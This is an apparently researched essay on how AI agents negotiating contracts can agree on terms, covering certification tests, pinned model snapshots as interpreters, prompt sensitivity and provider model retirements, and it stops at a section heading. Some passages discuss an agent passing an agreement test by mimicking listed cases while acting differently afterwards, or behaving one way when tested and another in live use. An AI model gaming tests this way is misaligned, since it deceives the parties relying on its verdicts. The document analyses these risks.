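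A strict test also rejects good terms. A term with a true contradiction rate of 1% completes 59 comparisons without a contradiction only 55% of the time. If the parties run 93 comparisons and tolerate one contradiction, the exact bound still holds and the same term passes 76% of the time.

Getting verdicts from a model takes few resources, so testing this many cases is practical when the agents only need to agree with each other. A shared example set takes more work because the parties also have to agree on the correct verdict for each case. In both approaches, the sample must be drawn at random from the cases the contract will cover. If the parties pick easy cases by hand, the bound doesn't apply, however many they pick.

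### Why agreed cases leave new ones open

*Knowledge Improvement and Diversity under Interaction-Driven Adaptation of Learned Ontologies* (Bourahla, Atencia and Euzenat, 2021) gives an example of two agents that hunt together. One has learned to hunt anything that can move and has no sharp nails, and the other hunts anything with eyes. Both would hunt a rabbit and leave a rock alone, so they would pass a test of the term "hunt" that used only rabbits and rocks. They would still disagree when they met a lion, which only the second agent would want to hunt.

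Any finite set of examples has this gap. With m untested cases, there are 2ᵐ ways to apply the term to them, all consistent with every verdict so far. Random sampling makes the gap much less serious by limiting how often the agents will disagree on untested cases of the same kind. But the limit holds only for the agents that took the test and for the mix of cases they saw. After an ontology change, the updated agent has never taken the test. The change can also create distinctions that no earlier verdict covered, as B's update did with "anonymised".

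Models that agree on the tested cases can still diverge on others. Rhodes (2026) found this in *Not Self-Decidable*, using a task close to reading contracts. He gave four models single requirements and asked whether each could be settled by a fixed check ("logs are retained for twenty-four months") or needed judgement ("the disclosure is adequate"). On clear cases the models agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. On 231 requirements from the EU AI Act and guidance by FINRA, a US financial regulator, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. Two companies that tested their agents on the clear cases would have certified the term, and the agents would then have disagreed about many of the regulatory requirements.

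The kappa figures exaggerate the drop somewhat, because kappa tends to be low when models use the labels at very different rates. Still, the models disagreed on 65% of the requirements from the AI Act. A company also couldn't correct for a known bias in the other side's model, because the bias can change with the type of text. On regulatory text, GPT-4o was the most cautious of the four models, wrongly calling 1% of the judgement requirements checkable. On a credit agent's rules it was the least cautious, with an error rate of 71%. Some of these models are old, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added was less cautious than all four on the credit agent's rules.

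Similar scores on a general benchmark are no evidence that two models would apply a term the same way. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared leading models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult exam questions. Pairs of models that each got more than 60% right still gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of the GPQA questions. A company that upgrades to a model with the same score may therefore get rather different interpretations of its contracts.

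Some results are more encouraging. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) studied 1,500 medical models and found that equally accurate models gave conflicting predictions for individual patients, but that larger and more accurate models conflicted less. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that even when many models are equally good, they may disagree far less than in the worst case. So the number of possible readings, 2ᵐ, matters less than how much the readings of real models overlap.

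Disagreement on unfamiliar cases may even be predictable. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that for neural networks on several datasets, agreement on familiar data rose in a straight line with agreement on altered data, such as photographs with added fog. Two companies with access to many pairs of models could use such a line to estimate how often their agents will disagree after a shift. They couldn't use it to predict which cases, though, and the relationship was weak on some datasets. Adding fog also doesn't test what happens when the categories themselves change, as they do in an ontology change.

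Adding a stress test of unusual cases may not help much. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested how well OLMo2 language models judge whether one sentence follows from another. After controlling for performance on familiar data, the study found no clear relation between results on one unfamiliar test set and results on the others. It measured accuracy rather than agreement between models, but it gives reason to doubt that passing one stress test predicts passing the next.

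### What worked examples do to a verdict

The parties can also use their examples as instructions by showing the agreed cases to both agents before each decision. This makes models agree more often. When Rhodes added a decision procedure and worked examples to his instructions, the share of disputed requirements fell by 31 percentage points on the AI Act and by 20 on the FINRA guidance.

The new agreement was often wrong. On the 71 requirements where the models now agreed, their answer was correct only 57.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% where they had agreed without help. The 71 were harder cases, and on those same requirements the earlier majority vote had been right 49.3% of the time, so the instructions did help a little. But always answering "checkable" would have scored 74.6%. Rhodes then swapped the eight worked examples for eight others that were just as correct. The models now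 settled a partly different group of requirements and were right 75.9% of the time. (His answer key for the regulatory texts came from another language model, so these accuracy figures are approximate.)

This is awkward for a contract, because two drafters who understand a term the same way could choose different sound examples and so create different obligations. A party that anticipated this would try to choose the examples itself.

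*UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, offers similar evidence. It gave models acting as judges four examples, two responses that respected human rights and two that didn't. The examples mainly changed how strictly the models judged responses. One lenient model improved a good deal, while Grok's overall score fell slightly.

A written definition may work as well as shared examples and cost less. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gave models either the full moderation policy of the social network Bluesky or ten past decisions per category, then compared their verdicts with human ones on 4,000 posts. On a random sample of posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples (F1 penalizes both missed violations and false alarms). Using the examples cost 2.7 times as much as using the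 policy on Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as much on GPT-5.6, partly because many examples contained images.

The choice of examples mattered here too, and typical posts from each category worked best. When Majumdar and colleagues instead picked the past decisions most similar to the post under review, false alarms across ten models rose from 13.6% to 28.7%. This suggests attaching a written rule to each term and illustrating it with typical examples, with the random test as a separate check.

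### Compounds, old verdicts and test behaviour

Certification covers single terms, but a contract usually combines them. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that two agents may pass the tests for "high" and "risk" and still disagree on "high-risk". *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) similarly found that models reached different verdicts when they applied a set of rules all at once than when they applied each rule separately. Better prompts, training and amendments to the rules reduced these inconsistencies, but none eliminated them.

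Even without such interactions, if a clause depends on five terms, each at the 5% limit, the agents may disagree on at least one of them in up to 25% of cases. They can avoid this by testing the whole clause as if it were one term. That is practical for the few clauses that decide who pays, but not for every combination of terms, since ten terms make 45 pairs.

Keeping the old example set is also difficult because an updated agent may think some of the old verdicts are mistakes. When Majumdar and colleagues had people review 1,000 posts that Bluesky had flagged as harmful, the reviewers judged 16.3% of them safe. This compares different judges, not one judge before and after an update, but an agent whose concepts have changed would presumably find similar errors in its own record. The agent could treat the listed cases as exceptions, repeating the agreed verdicts on them and using its new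 concept everywhere else, and it would still pass any test drawn from the list.

Fresh cases prevent this, but they come without agreed verdicts, so the test can show only that the agents agree now. If both companies move to new models that share a new reading of the term, the agents will pass the retest even though the term no longer means what the companies agreed to. Models do share such tendencies. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled the reasons for pupils' mistakes in maths tutoring. They agreed with each other more than two human raters did before discussing their differences. Yet the models' consensus matched the final human labels with a kappa of only 0.568, no better than the best single model. If a contract is supposed to bind the companies and not just their software, some of its test cases need human verdicts.

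An agent may also answer one way in the test and act another way afterwards. Schoenegger and colleagues think current architectures probably can't do this, because the agent would have to recognise the test, foresee how its answers affect later dealings, keep up the deception and then change its behaviour. This doesn't reassure me about contracts, because the company running the agent could do the planning itself, for example by sending test questions to its old model and live cases to the new one. Random test dates and secret test events, which Schoenegger and colleagues suggest for more capable agents, would make this harder. Better still, the parties could take the verdicts from real transactions, where a false answer has a cost.

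### Which agent gives way

When a term fails a retest, the two agents renegotiate its reading. The protocol counts each agent's assents and dissents on the term, leaving out neutral answers, and treats the agent with more of them as more "entrenched." The other agent adopts that agent's reading, and both take the test again. Schoenegger and colleagues call this a simple heuristic and expect that some uses will need something more sophisticated.

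In a commercial dispute, the rule would reward firm answers whether or not the agent had grounds for them. An agent that returns "neutral" on hard cases because it is uncertain would lose to one that always takes a side. Any company that expects a dispute can instruct its agent never to return "neutral".

Bourahla and colleagues use a different rule, under which the agent that has done worse at its recent tasks gives way. In the hunting example, if the agent that hunts anything with eyes has the lower payoff, it splits that category in two. It then avoids animals that can move and have sharp nails, and continues to hunt the rest. In 5,400 simulations with two to 40 agents, the agents came to always agree on what to do. Most of the time their decisions also became more accurate, and they didn't need to end up with the same ontology.

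That last result means that two agents can settle their obligations under an agreement without merging their categories. But the rule works because each object has one correct decision and the agents earn more by making it. The seller in a contract earns more when "defective" covers fewer goods, so its profits don't show whether it reads the word correctly.

### Testing the 400 records

Suppose A and B had certified the term "anonymised" before their deal. They used it the same way then, so it would have correctly passed. After B's update, they disagree on 400 of the 10,000 records, or 4%. If they retest every record and allow up to 5% disagreement, they will renew the certificate despite still disagreeing on those 400.

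A small retest would be more likely to fail the term. A random sample of 59 records has a 91% chance of including at least one of the 400, and one is enough for a fail. But the term would fail only because the sample is too small to distinguish 4% from 5%. The sensible remedy is a lower limit. With a limit of 1% and a sample of 299 records, the term is practically certain to fail the retest. The parties should set the limit according to how much harm one wrong verdict could do, which can be a great deal for personal data.

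A shared set of examples might not have settled the dispute. If the parties had chosen obvious cases, some with names and some without, B's new model might reproduce every verdict and still reject the 400. If the set included one of the 400 with the verdict "anonymised", A could argue that the other 399 are like it, and B could reply that the parties had agreed on one record, not on a rule. The verdict alone can't settle that argument, because it doesn't record which feature of the example counted. Adding a short reason such as "contains no name or identity number" would have favoured A, while "nobody could trace this person" would have favoured B.

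The entrenchment rule doesn't help either. If A assents to all 10,000 records while B assents to 9,600 and dissents on 400, they tie, because each has 10,000 decided verdicts. If B instead returns "neutral" on records it is unsure how to identify, A's reading prevails, even though B knows more about the records.

Once the term "anonymised" fails, the protocol stops both agents from using it in later decisions that require agreement. This protects their next order. But A has already delivered the records, and withdrawing a certificate doesn't determine whether B owes money for the 400. The parties need a fallback rule or a new bargain to settle that.

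## Naming a fixed model as the interpreter

A failed test doesn't determine whether B owes money for the 400 records. A pinned snapshot would give A and B an answer, because both would still use the model version they named at signing to interpret the term.

### What the parties have to name

Specifying only a model's version leaves its interpretations uncertain, because the same model can answer the same question in different ways. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, explain that a chatbot combines each question with a hidden system prompt, which the developer can change without users noticing, and may also include material from earlier chats. The model then picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most probable words, and a number called the seed fixes the random draws.

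These details can change the answer. In a 2024 insurance case, *Snell v. United Specialty*, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Waldon and colleagues report that Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert later put Newsom's question to ChatGPT 100 times. It answered yes 68 times. In 18 other answers it said the work could be landscaping, though not in the traditional sense, and in the remaining 14 it said the answer depended on further conditions.

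A usable agreement therefore has to fix the full prompt, the temperature and the seed along with the version. If the provider doesn't let users set a seed, the parties can agree on a number of runs and follow the majority. *Generative Gap Filling* adds the harness to this list (how the model is deployed and which tools it can use), since a model with web access may find details about the parties and their dispute. The parties also need an input format specifying which documents and facts the model receives and who supplies them, and this is the most important of these terms after an ontology change.

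### The choice-of-model clause

The sample clause in *Generative Gap Filling* sends disputes about any "omitted or ambiguous term" to a named model "in the first instance", which seems to leave the final decision to a court. The clause specifies the model as "version Y or any successor", so parties who copied it would let each new release interpret their contract. If A and B want one fixed version, they would need to delete "or any successor".

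The parties should also say explicitly that the model version is fixed, because lawyers disagree about what a clause means when it doesn't specify this. Arbel and Hoffman rely on a 2006 ruling by a federal court in Connecticut, which held that a contract's reference to industry rules included later revisions. They acknowledge that Kenneth Adams's manual on contract drafting takes the opposite view, that a reference with no version means the version in force at signing. Their own rule also covers models that disappear, since a clause that names no version then applies to the successor. A clause that fixes the version needs a separate fallback rule in case that version changes or becomes unavailable.

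The parties choose the model before any dispute so that neither can pick a favourable one afterwards. They can still look for a favourable model during the negotiation. A seller of data, for example, can test several models before signing and propose the one that interprets "anonymised" most loosely. But the buyer can then test the same models and refuse.

Arbel and Hoffman concede that some courts may not enforce such a clause, because it selects a method of interpretation. They compare it to terms that courts already respect, such as those naming a dictionary or a particular edition of a psychiatric manual.

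Arbel and Hoffman expect the clause to change how people draft. Before signing, both sides would run the contract through the chosen model, have an AI generate situations the text doesn't cover, and see how the model would resolve each one. Fewer of the remaining gaps would be oversights. A gap could mean both sides liked the model's prediction and saw no need to write it down, in which case a court has good reason to enforce it. Or one side may have disliked the prediction and kept quiet to save the deal. They think a court should look at the drafting history to tell which happened, including whether both sides could see the prediction and whether they had tried and failed to agree on the point.

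AI agents could easily test thousands of cases this way before each deal, but only cases that someone can already describe. A and B could have asked the model about records with and without names. They would have asked about combinations of harmless fields only if one of them had already thought of the problem.

Naming a panel of models has limited benefits. In *Generative Gap Filling*, six models tended to make mistakes on the same contracts, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among six independent interpreters. A strict-majority rule also produced no answer on eight of 119 contracts. Arbel and Hoffman advise parties who name a panel to include a rule for ties and to treat disagreement among the models as a reason to argue the point in court in the ordinary way.

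### How well models recover a missing term

To test whether models can read contracts this well, Arbel and Hoffman took real, signed contracts and masked a clause. They then asked readers to predict what it provided, given the rest of the contract and a dispute that the clause would decide. Since they knew the hidden text, they could mark each answer right or wrong. The main experiment used three disputes:

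- A rapper cancels a concert after a fall, and his booking agency claims its commission. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission unless its own gross negligence had stopped the show.
- An injured worker hires lawyers, then accepts a $60,000 settlement the next day without consulting them. The hidden clause made him owe their full percentage fee.
- A tea company tells its bottle supplier to expect an extra order of 110,000 bottles, then refuses to take them. The hidden clause let the supplier charge for stock it had made on the strength of a forecast.

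Readers chose among four answers, so guessing would score 25%. The 465 lay readers averaged 55%, the 77 law students did slightly better, and the 48 lawyers and judges reached 59%. Six leading models, each run 20 times, averaged 88%, and individual models ranged from 70% to 100%. On the bottles, however, the models only matched the lay readers. The lawyers did worse than both because many assumed, as is common in the trade, that only signed orders count.

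The later tests show what the models were relying on.

| What the models read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The three contracts with one clause masked | 88% |
| The same contracts, rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| The title and the dispute, without the contract | 68% |
| 119 further contracts, mostly filed in 2026 | 87% |
| Those whose hidden clause followed the usual rule | 93.6% |
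| Those whose hidden clause reversed the usual rule | 59.8% |

A model sorted the 119 clauses into usual and unusual ones, so Arbel and Hoffman call the last two figures suggestive. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and one-third from the contract's wording. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, each of which had a clause that reversed a convention.

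The result is encouraging for parties who want a fixed interpreter for an ordinary deal. A model snapshot will mostly give them what people in their trade would have agreed on when its training ended. If they want something unusual, they need to write it down, because the snapshot will tend to fill the gap with the usual rule.

The experiment provides much less evidence about changing concepts, because no model read a contract before and after an ontology change. The task also differed, since the models had to predict a missing clause, whereas A and B have the clause and disagree about whether its key word covers a new case. The missing clause had a right answer because the original parties had agreed on it and signed it. A and B never chose between their two readings of "anonymised", so there is no agreed answer for a model to recover. Arbel and Hoffman exclude gaps where the parties had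 no agreement to find.

Arbel and Hoffman also limit their argument to contracts that people wrote. A model can infer something about the missing clauses of such a contract from the visible ones because people traded them off against each other. They warn that AI agents assemble contracts through a different process, so a model may fill the gaps just as smoothly without tracking any human intention. They suggest that courts might look instead at the instructions each company gave its agent. For an agreement between A and B, the input format would have to include those instructions, which the companies may not want to show each other.

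### The case against models as readers

Some legal scholars doubt that courts should let language models interpret contracts at all. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) describes a reliability gap, because small changes to a model, its settings or its input can reverse the answer, and an epistemic gap, because even a steady answer may not measure what it is supposed to. The paper compares relying on such an answer to estimating the temperature of the sun by surveying people who eat breakfast cereal, which would yield only opinions, however well the survey was run.

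Grimmelmann and colleagues reworked examples that *Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2023) had used to introduce the idea. One was the insurance litigation after Hurricane Katrina, which depended on whether "flood" includes flooding caused by people. *Generative Interpretation* had measured how closely models associate the policy's flood clause with various causes of flooding, and had called such measurements fragile. Grimmelmann and colleagues found that minor choices of this sort could change the outcome of a case.

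Arbel and Hoffman reply to the epistemic objection with the masking experiment, which answers it for one kind of question, where the parties had agreed on a term and the researchers knew what it was. On reliability, they point out that models from different companies, with different prompts, mostly gave the same answers.

Two companies can also tolerate the epistemic gap more easily than a court can. A judge has to justify the result to people who never chose the method, but A and B may agree to accept a model's reading much as they might accept an arbitrator's. *Generative Gap Filling* makes a similar point about AI arbitrators, which parties opt into. A and B need a verdict that both could have foreseen when they signed, so reliability matters more to them than whether the model has found a word's true meaning.

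In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Jonathan Choi put five contested legal questions to models, each in 2,000 different phrasings, and concluded that their judgments are highly sensitive to the phrasing, the choice of model and how researchers process the output. Arbel and Hoffman reanalysed his figures in *Generative Gap Filling* and found that GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict on three of the questions, but its verdicts on the other two were split nearly evenly. They add that all five are among the hardest questions that appeal courts see, and that the models' answers differed from the average human answer about as much as a typical person's did.

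This is a fair defence of models against human judges, but it helps A and B less, because the disputes that reach an interpreter tend to be the hard ones. Even on the steadiest question, up to 36 of the 2,000 phrasings (1.8%) changed the verdict, and the losing side needs to find only one of them. Fixing the prompt at signing removes most of this freedom to choose a phrasing.

Waldon and colleagues call the danger "prejudiced prompting". They asked a small open model, Ministral 8B, about "landscaping" and "physically restrained", with a low temperature and a fixed seed so that anyone could reproduce the answers. Very slight changes to the question still led to opposite results. They present this as a demonstration on one small model and say larger models may be harder to steer. Arbel and Hoffman propose that each side disclose its model, prompt and settings, that the other side be able to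 run its own query, and that courts punish anyone who manipulates the output. That might work in a lawsuit over a large sum, but it would defeat the purpose of naming a model as interpreter for agents that settle thousands of small deals a day.

There is also evidence that models understand ordinary words differently from people. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with people's answers to similar legal questions and found at best a moderate correlation. A workshop version from the same year found that even the best models predicted people's judgments poorly. But Arbel and Hoffman cite Johannes Kruse, who used models to simulate 2,835 people's answers about ordinary meaning and got close to the real ones. A mismatch between models and people matters to A and B only if they want "anonymised" to mean what most people mean by it. If they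 want a predictable verdict, they can test the snapshot on their own cases before signing.

### Why the argument moves to the facts

A pinned snapshot removes one source of dispute. B's update can't change the verdict on the same inputs, so B gains nothing by choosing a convenient time to update. But the parties still have to describe the facts in terms the snapshot can handle, and they write that description after the dispute has begun.

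Suppose A and B named B's old model as the interpreter, with a fixed prompt asking whether a record meets the promise. For one of the 400 records, A writes that it contains a postcode, an occupation and the date of an operation, but no name or identity number. B writes that its new model has worked out from the record who the person is. Both descriptions are true, but the old model would probably accept the record on A's. It would probably reject it on B's, because its training text will have included the idea that records without names can identify people. The parties would then argue about whether B's discovery belongs in the description, rather than about what "anonymised" means, and the same money would depend on the answer.

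The input format can exclude B's statement by allowing only the record as A delivered it. The snapshot would then presumably pass all 10,000 records. But whoever drafted the format would then have chosen between the two readings, perhaps without noticing.

If each side may submit its own account of the facts, the fixed prompt no longer protects them much, because a party can put into its account whatever it can't put into the question. Even a small change in wording can affect the answer. *Generative Gap Filling* described disputes from 145 contracts in neutral terms and asked each question twice, once whether one party should win and once whether the other should. The two answers were inconsistent about 15% of the time. Descriptions written by opposing companies are unlikely to be neutral, so they could sway the answers further.

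The parties could run the snapshot on each account separately and accept a verdict only if both runs agree. Otherwise a fallback rule would apply, such as splitting the price of the disputed records. But a party that expects to lose would rather have half than nothing, so it has a reason to write an account that forces a split. Charging a fee to any party whose account a human reviewer finds misleading would discourage this, but then the parties would need a human reviewer.

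Raw evidence works better for terms that several observations can settle. For "delivered", the input could be the carrier's scan and the buyer's stock count, without commentary. But these terms also need an interpreter least. Other terms still face de Blanc's translation problem, because describing a new fact in old categories already requires a map from one to the other.

### Things that didn't exist at signing

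A snapshot may also misread something that appeared after its training ended. Suppose A stops sending rows of data and instead sends a small model for each patient, which B can question about that patient's history. The model's file contains only numbers, so the snapshot may well answer that it doesn't include a name and approve the file, even though B could get the name by asking the model a few questions.

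The evidence for this kind of error is indirect. In the bottle dispute, Arbel and Hoffman asked a follow-up question about what price the supplier could charge. In the 84 runs where the models answered the first question correctly, they never answered the follow-up correctly. In 81 of those runs, the model chose the contract price, which appears prominently in the first section, over the prices in the hidden clause. This test used an unusual clause rather than an unknown technology, but both tempt a reader to fall back on what is familiar.

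With web access, the snapshot could look up new things, but its verdict would then depend on what the web contained that day, and either party could publish pages for it to find. The parties could instead attach a short explanation of the new technology, but they would have to agree on the wording. Calling the patient model "a compressed record" supports a different verdict from calling it "a way to question the patient's file".

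### When one party can predict the verdict

The settings that make a snapshot's verdict reproducible also let a party learn the verdict in advance. This is useful to both parties at signing, but later it can favour the one with the more capable agent.

Suppose A updates too, and its new agent can identify people as easily as B's can. The agent tests thousands of sample records on the snapshot and learns that a record passes as long as it has no explicit identifier, even if it includes a full date of birth and a rare job title. Removing those fields costs money, so A stops removing them, and every later delivery still passes. A human judge who saw this once would probably be suspicious the next time, but the snapshot will keep making the same mistake until the agreement ends.

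A more capable agent can also use its forecasts when drafting. Arbel and Hoffman worry about a party that dislikes the model's prediction and keeps quiet. A party that likes a prediction the other side hasn't noticed has the same reason to keep quiet. Their test of whether both sides had access to the prediction would miss this, because two agents with equal access to a model can differ greatly in their skill at finding the cases that matter.

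Keeping the prompt or the seed secret until a dispute arises would make such searches harder, but it would also stop honest parties from testing the contract before they sign. A duty of good faith seems the better remedy. It would let a court set aside a verdict if one party had designed its performance around a known error. A human would again interpret the contract in the worst cases, and the snapshot's verdict would stand in the rest.

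### Mistakes that both sides can see

By the time of the dispute, both A and B may know that the 400 records identify people, but the snapshot still passes them. The companies can amend the contract if both want a different result, so the old reading survives only when one of them benefits from it. Here A benefits because it gets paid in full. From A's perspective, this is the protection it agreed to. It prepared the records to the standard of the time and doesn't have to renegotiate because B bought a better model. Loan contracts that freeze accounting rules at signing make a similar trade-off.

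The people in the records didn't agree to any of this. A verdict that their data is "anonymised" doesn't make it harder to identify them, and a regulator has no reason to accept the parties' choice of interpreter. Arbel and Hoffman likewise leave judges to decide when public policy should override a model's reading.

A and B could limit the damage by using the snapshot only to decide whether A had earned its payment, based on the records as delivered. A separate clause would require either company to restrict any record once it knew that the record identified someone, regardless of the snapshot's verdict. B would then pay for all 10,000 records but have to restrict 400 of them. If B thinks that risk is too great, it can ask for a lower price at signing, when both companies still have other trading partners to choose from.

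## Whether a pinned model version stays available and unchanged

A and B can rely on a pinned snapshot only if it still runs when a dispute arises and still gives the same verdicts as when they tested it before signing. Few companies have their own copies of the models they use. Most send requests to a provider using a model name such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and the provider may replace or retire the model behind that name (product drift) or keep the model but serve it differently (version drift).

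### The same test a year later

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, looked for both kinds of drift by having language models play a venture capitalist. Each model read a short start-up pitch and a line about the founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Combining 36 names with six universities, three of them elite, gave 216 founders, and each model judged every founder 25 times. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, sending 248,400 requests in all.

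The test measures bias in investment decisions, so it isn't direct evidence of how models read contracts. But it involves sending the same text to the same model name a year apart, as A and B would do with a snapshot.

Three of the four models from September 2025 were no longer available through the same services. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. Together AI, which hosts other firms' models, had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used. Only GPT-4.1 was still available, under a dated name of the kind a contract would specify.

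GPT-4.1's answers had changed. In 2025, it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. A year later it gave them €12,966 more, and the gap had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The advantage of founders with French names over those with White American names, previously 0.30 standard deviations, disappeared. The penalty for attending a Chinese university rather than an American one shrank by 60%, and the penalty for a British one by 79%. A joint test of all nine effects that Facchini measured gave p = 0.005, so if nothing had changed, a difference this large would appear by chance about once in 200 tests. Five weeks later, the elite gap was 0.38, almost the same as in September.

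The evidence that the overall pattern changed is fairly good, but no single change passes the strictest test, which accounts for differences between founder names and the number of comparisons. In 2025, Facchini didn't log which model the server reported, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so only the code that sent the requests shows that they went to GPT-4.1. Outputs can't show whether OpenAI served the same model differently or swapped it for another. Facchini also formed the drift hypotheses after collecting the data from both Septembers, and presents the tests as a check on consistency with the theory.

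The results for two newer models changed within five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's elite gap rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the change passed the strict test. In the October run, the first five rounds of requests took 48 minutes and the other 20 took 18, so Anthropic may have changed something about the service partway through, but Facchini can't rule out noise. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had changed almost as much between the two halves of the September run, so Facchini treats the drop as instability rather than drift.

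Before relying on a snapshot, A and B should therefore measure how much its verdicts vary when nobody has changed anything. They can do this by running their test cases several times around the date of signing. Otherwise, either company could present ordinary variation as proof that the provider altered the model.

### What stayed the same, and which terms it favours

The main effect kept its direction in all 16 runs on the original pitch, which covered models from five providers. Founders from elite universities got more money each time. Facchini then tried six pitches on six models, and the effect was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations and passed the strict test in 33. All three combinations that failed the test used GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini's explanation is that providers train their models on similar data, so the models can all share a bias that survives the replacement of any one of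 them.

The effect's size was much less stable, ranging from 0.17 to 0.88 in the 16 runs on the original pitch. The effect could also shift from how much founders received to whether they were funded at all. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,400 more. Anyone who tracked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by two-thirds.

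Suppose two companies had agreed in 2025 that an investment agent needs a human reviewer if GPT-4.1 favours elite founders by more than €15,000. The clause would have required a reviewer in September 2025 but not in September 2026, even though the model name and the prompts were the same. A clause that applied whenever the model favoured elite founders at all would have given the same result both times. Parties who name a snapshot should therefore avoid thresholds close to the values they expect, for much the same reason that coarse terms translate better between ontologies.

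GPT-4.1 chose to invest in this pitch every time in all three months, though the average amount fell by 4.7% over the year. The consistent decisions are only mildly reassuring, because a model that always agrees to invest is probably far from refusing. The snapshot's verdicts on records with names attached are likely to be just as steady, but the 400 disputed records are closer to the boundary, where a small change in the model could reverse the verdict.

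If most models trained before a certain date read "anonymised" as "no names attached", A and B could replace one of these models with another and keep the same reading. That would preserve their bargain even if the reading is wrong.

### What providers promise

Facchini coded 43 passages from the public documents of six companies, as they stood on 29 October 2026, to find out what notice customers can expect. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same or that the company would announce changes to it, and every contract let the company change or discontinue the service. The notice periods appear instead in documentation, which the company can edit. Facchini was the only coder and used a language model for help. Large customers may also have negotiated better terms in private.

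The table combines Facchini's findings with the retirement dates that OpenAI lists and those in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Provider | Minimum notice for a generally available model | Notice given in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months; GPT-5: 6 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.1: 61 days |
| Google | None stated | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months |
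| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: only a removal date published |

Facchini could compare promised and actual notice in two cases, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large 2411, and both providers gave less notice than they had promised. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no stated reason for the short notice on GPT-4.1. OpenAI did give six months' notice for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1, so its promise has some value. Anthropic promises less notice and has kept its promise, giving at least 60 days for every retirement on its list since 2024.

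A notice period doesn't protect customers from interruptions. According to Facchini, Anthropic's Fable models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and Fable 5 returned with the same weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and a new safety filter. If A and B had named Fable 5 as interpreter, they couldn't have used it to settle a dispute for those 19 days. Agreements with payment deadlines need a fallback rule for such interruptions.

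How long a version lasts matters more to a contract than how much warning the provider gives before retiring it. GPT-4.1 will have been available for 21 months when OpenAI shuts it down on 14 January 2027. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year from the date in its name. Microsoft's *model retirements* gives the most predictable schedule. Models retire 18 months after launch, on a date customers can look up from the start, though Microsoft may retire a model early over security or compliance problems. After 12 months, only existing customers can use the model, so a third party hired to run the snapshot late in the agreement might not get access.

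Anthropic gives earliest retirement dates for many of its models, and Google's *model versions* does the same. The parties can use these dates to decide how long their agreement should last, although Anthropic labels its dates tentative. Preview versions are a poor choice because OpenAI may retire them with as little as two weeks' notice, and Google set a shutdown date of 5 October 2026 for a preview agent whose name dates it to May 2026.

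### Errors are safer than redirects

A request for a retired model fails on Anthropic's platforms and typically on Google Cloud, so the parties know they have lost their interpreter and their fallback rule can take over. Elsewhere, the provider may send the request to a newer model that the parties never chose, and that model returns an ordinary-looking verdict.

When Gemini 3.7 Flash became generally available on 13 August 2026, Google had announced no shutdown date, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), an independent log of developer updates. Facchini found that from 8 October, 56 days later, Google routed requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name continued to work, and Google disclosed the change in its changelog. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, another third-party log, lists the same kind of redirect for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from 1 December 2026.

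Model names without a version number carry this risk by design. Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy* warns that such a name switches automatically to newer models, which may silently change behaviour and price, and advises customers to name an exact version. An exact version still needs monitoring because it can be retired. In a changelog entry of 29 September 2026, Mistral AI gave the next day as the retirement date for version 4.0 of its document-reading model, though it may have warned customers earlier by other means.

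Facchini found that the companies in the sample disclosed model changes on websites, if at all, and not in the model's responses. Some warnings are machine-readable, such as the shutdown dates OpenAI publishes in a list that software can query. Oracle's *Get notified about model retirement dates in OCI Generative AI* (2025) says that since July 2025, every response from a deprecated model on Oracle's service has included the model's retirement date in a header. Agents would learn of a retirement from such a header during their ordinary work.

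Providers can also withdraw settings and services that a contract relies on. Anthropic removed the temperature setting in the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026. Requests that include the setting now return an error there, so a contract that fixes the temperature at zero can't run as written. OpenAI is ending its service for storing reusable prompts on 30 November 2026, so A and B should put the whole prompt in the contract, not a link to a stored copy. OpenAI also shuts down customised versions of a model along with the original, so A and B should expect to lose an interpreter they have trained on their own examples when the provider retires the base model.

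### Three ways to keep the model

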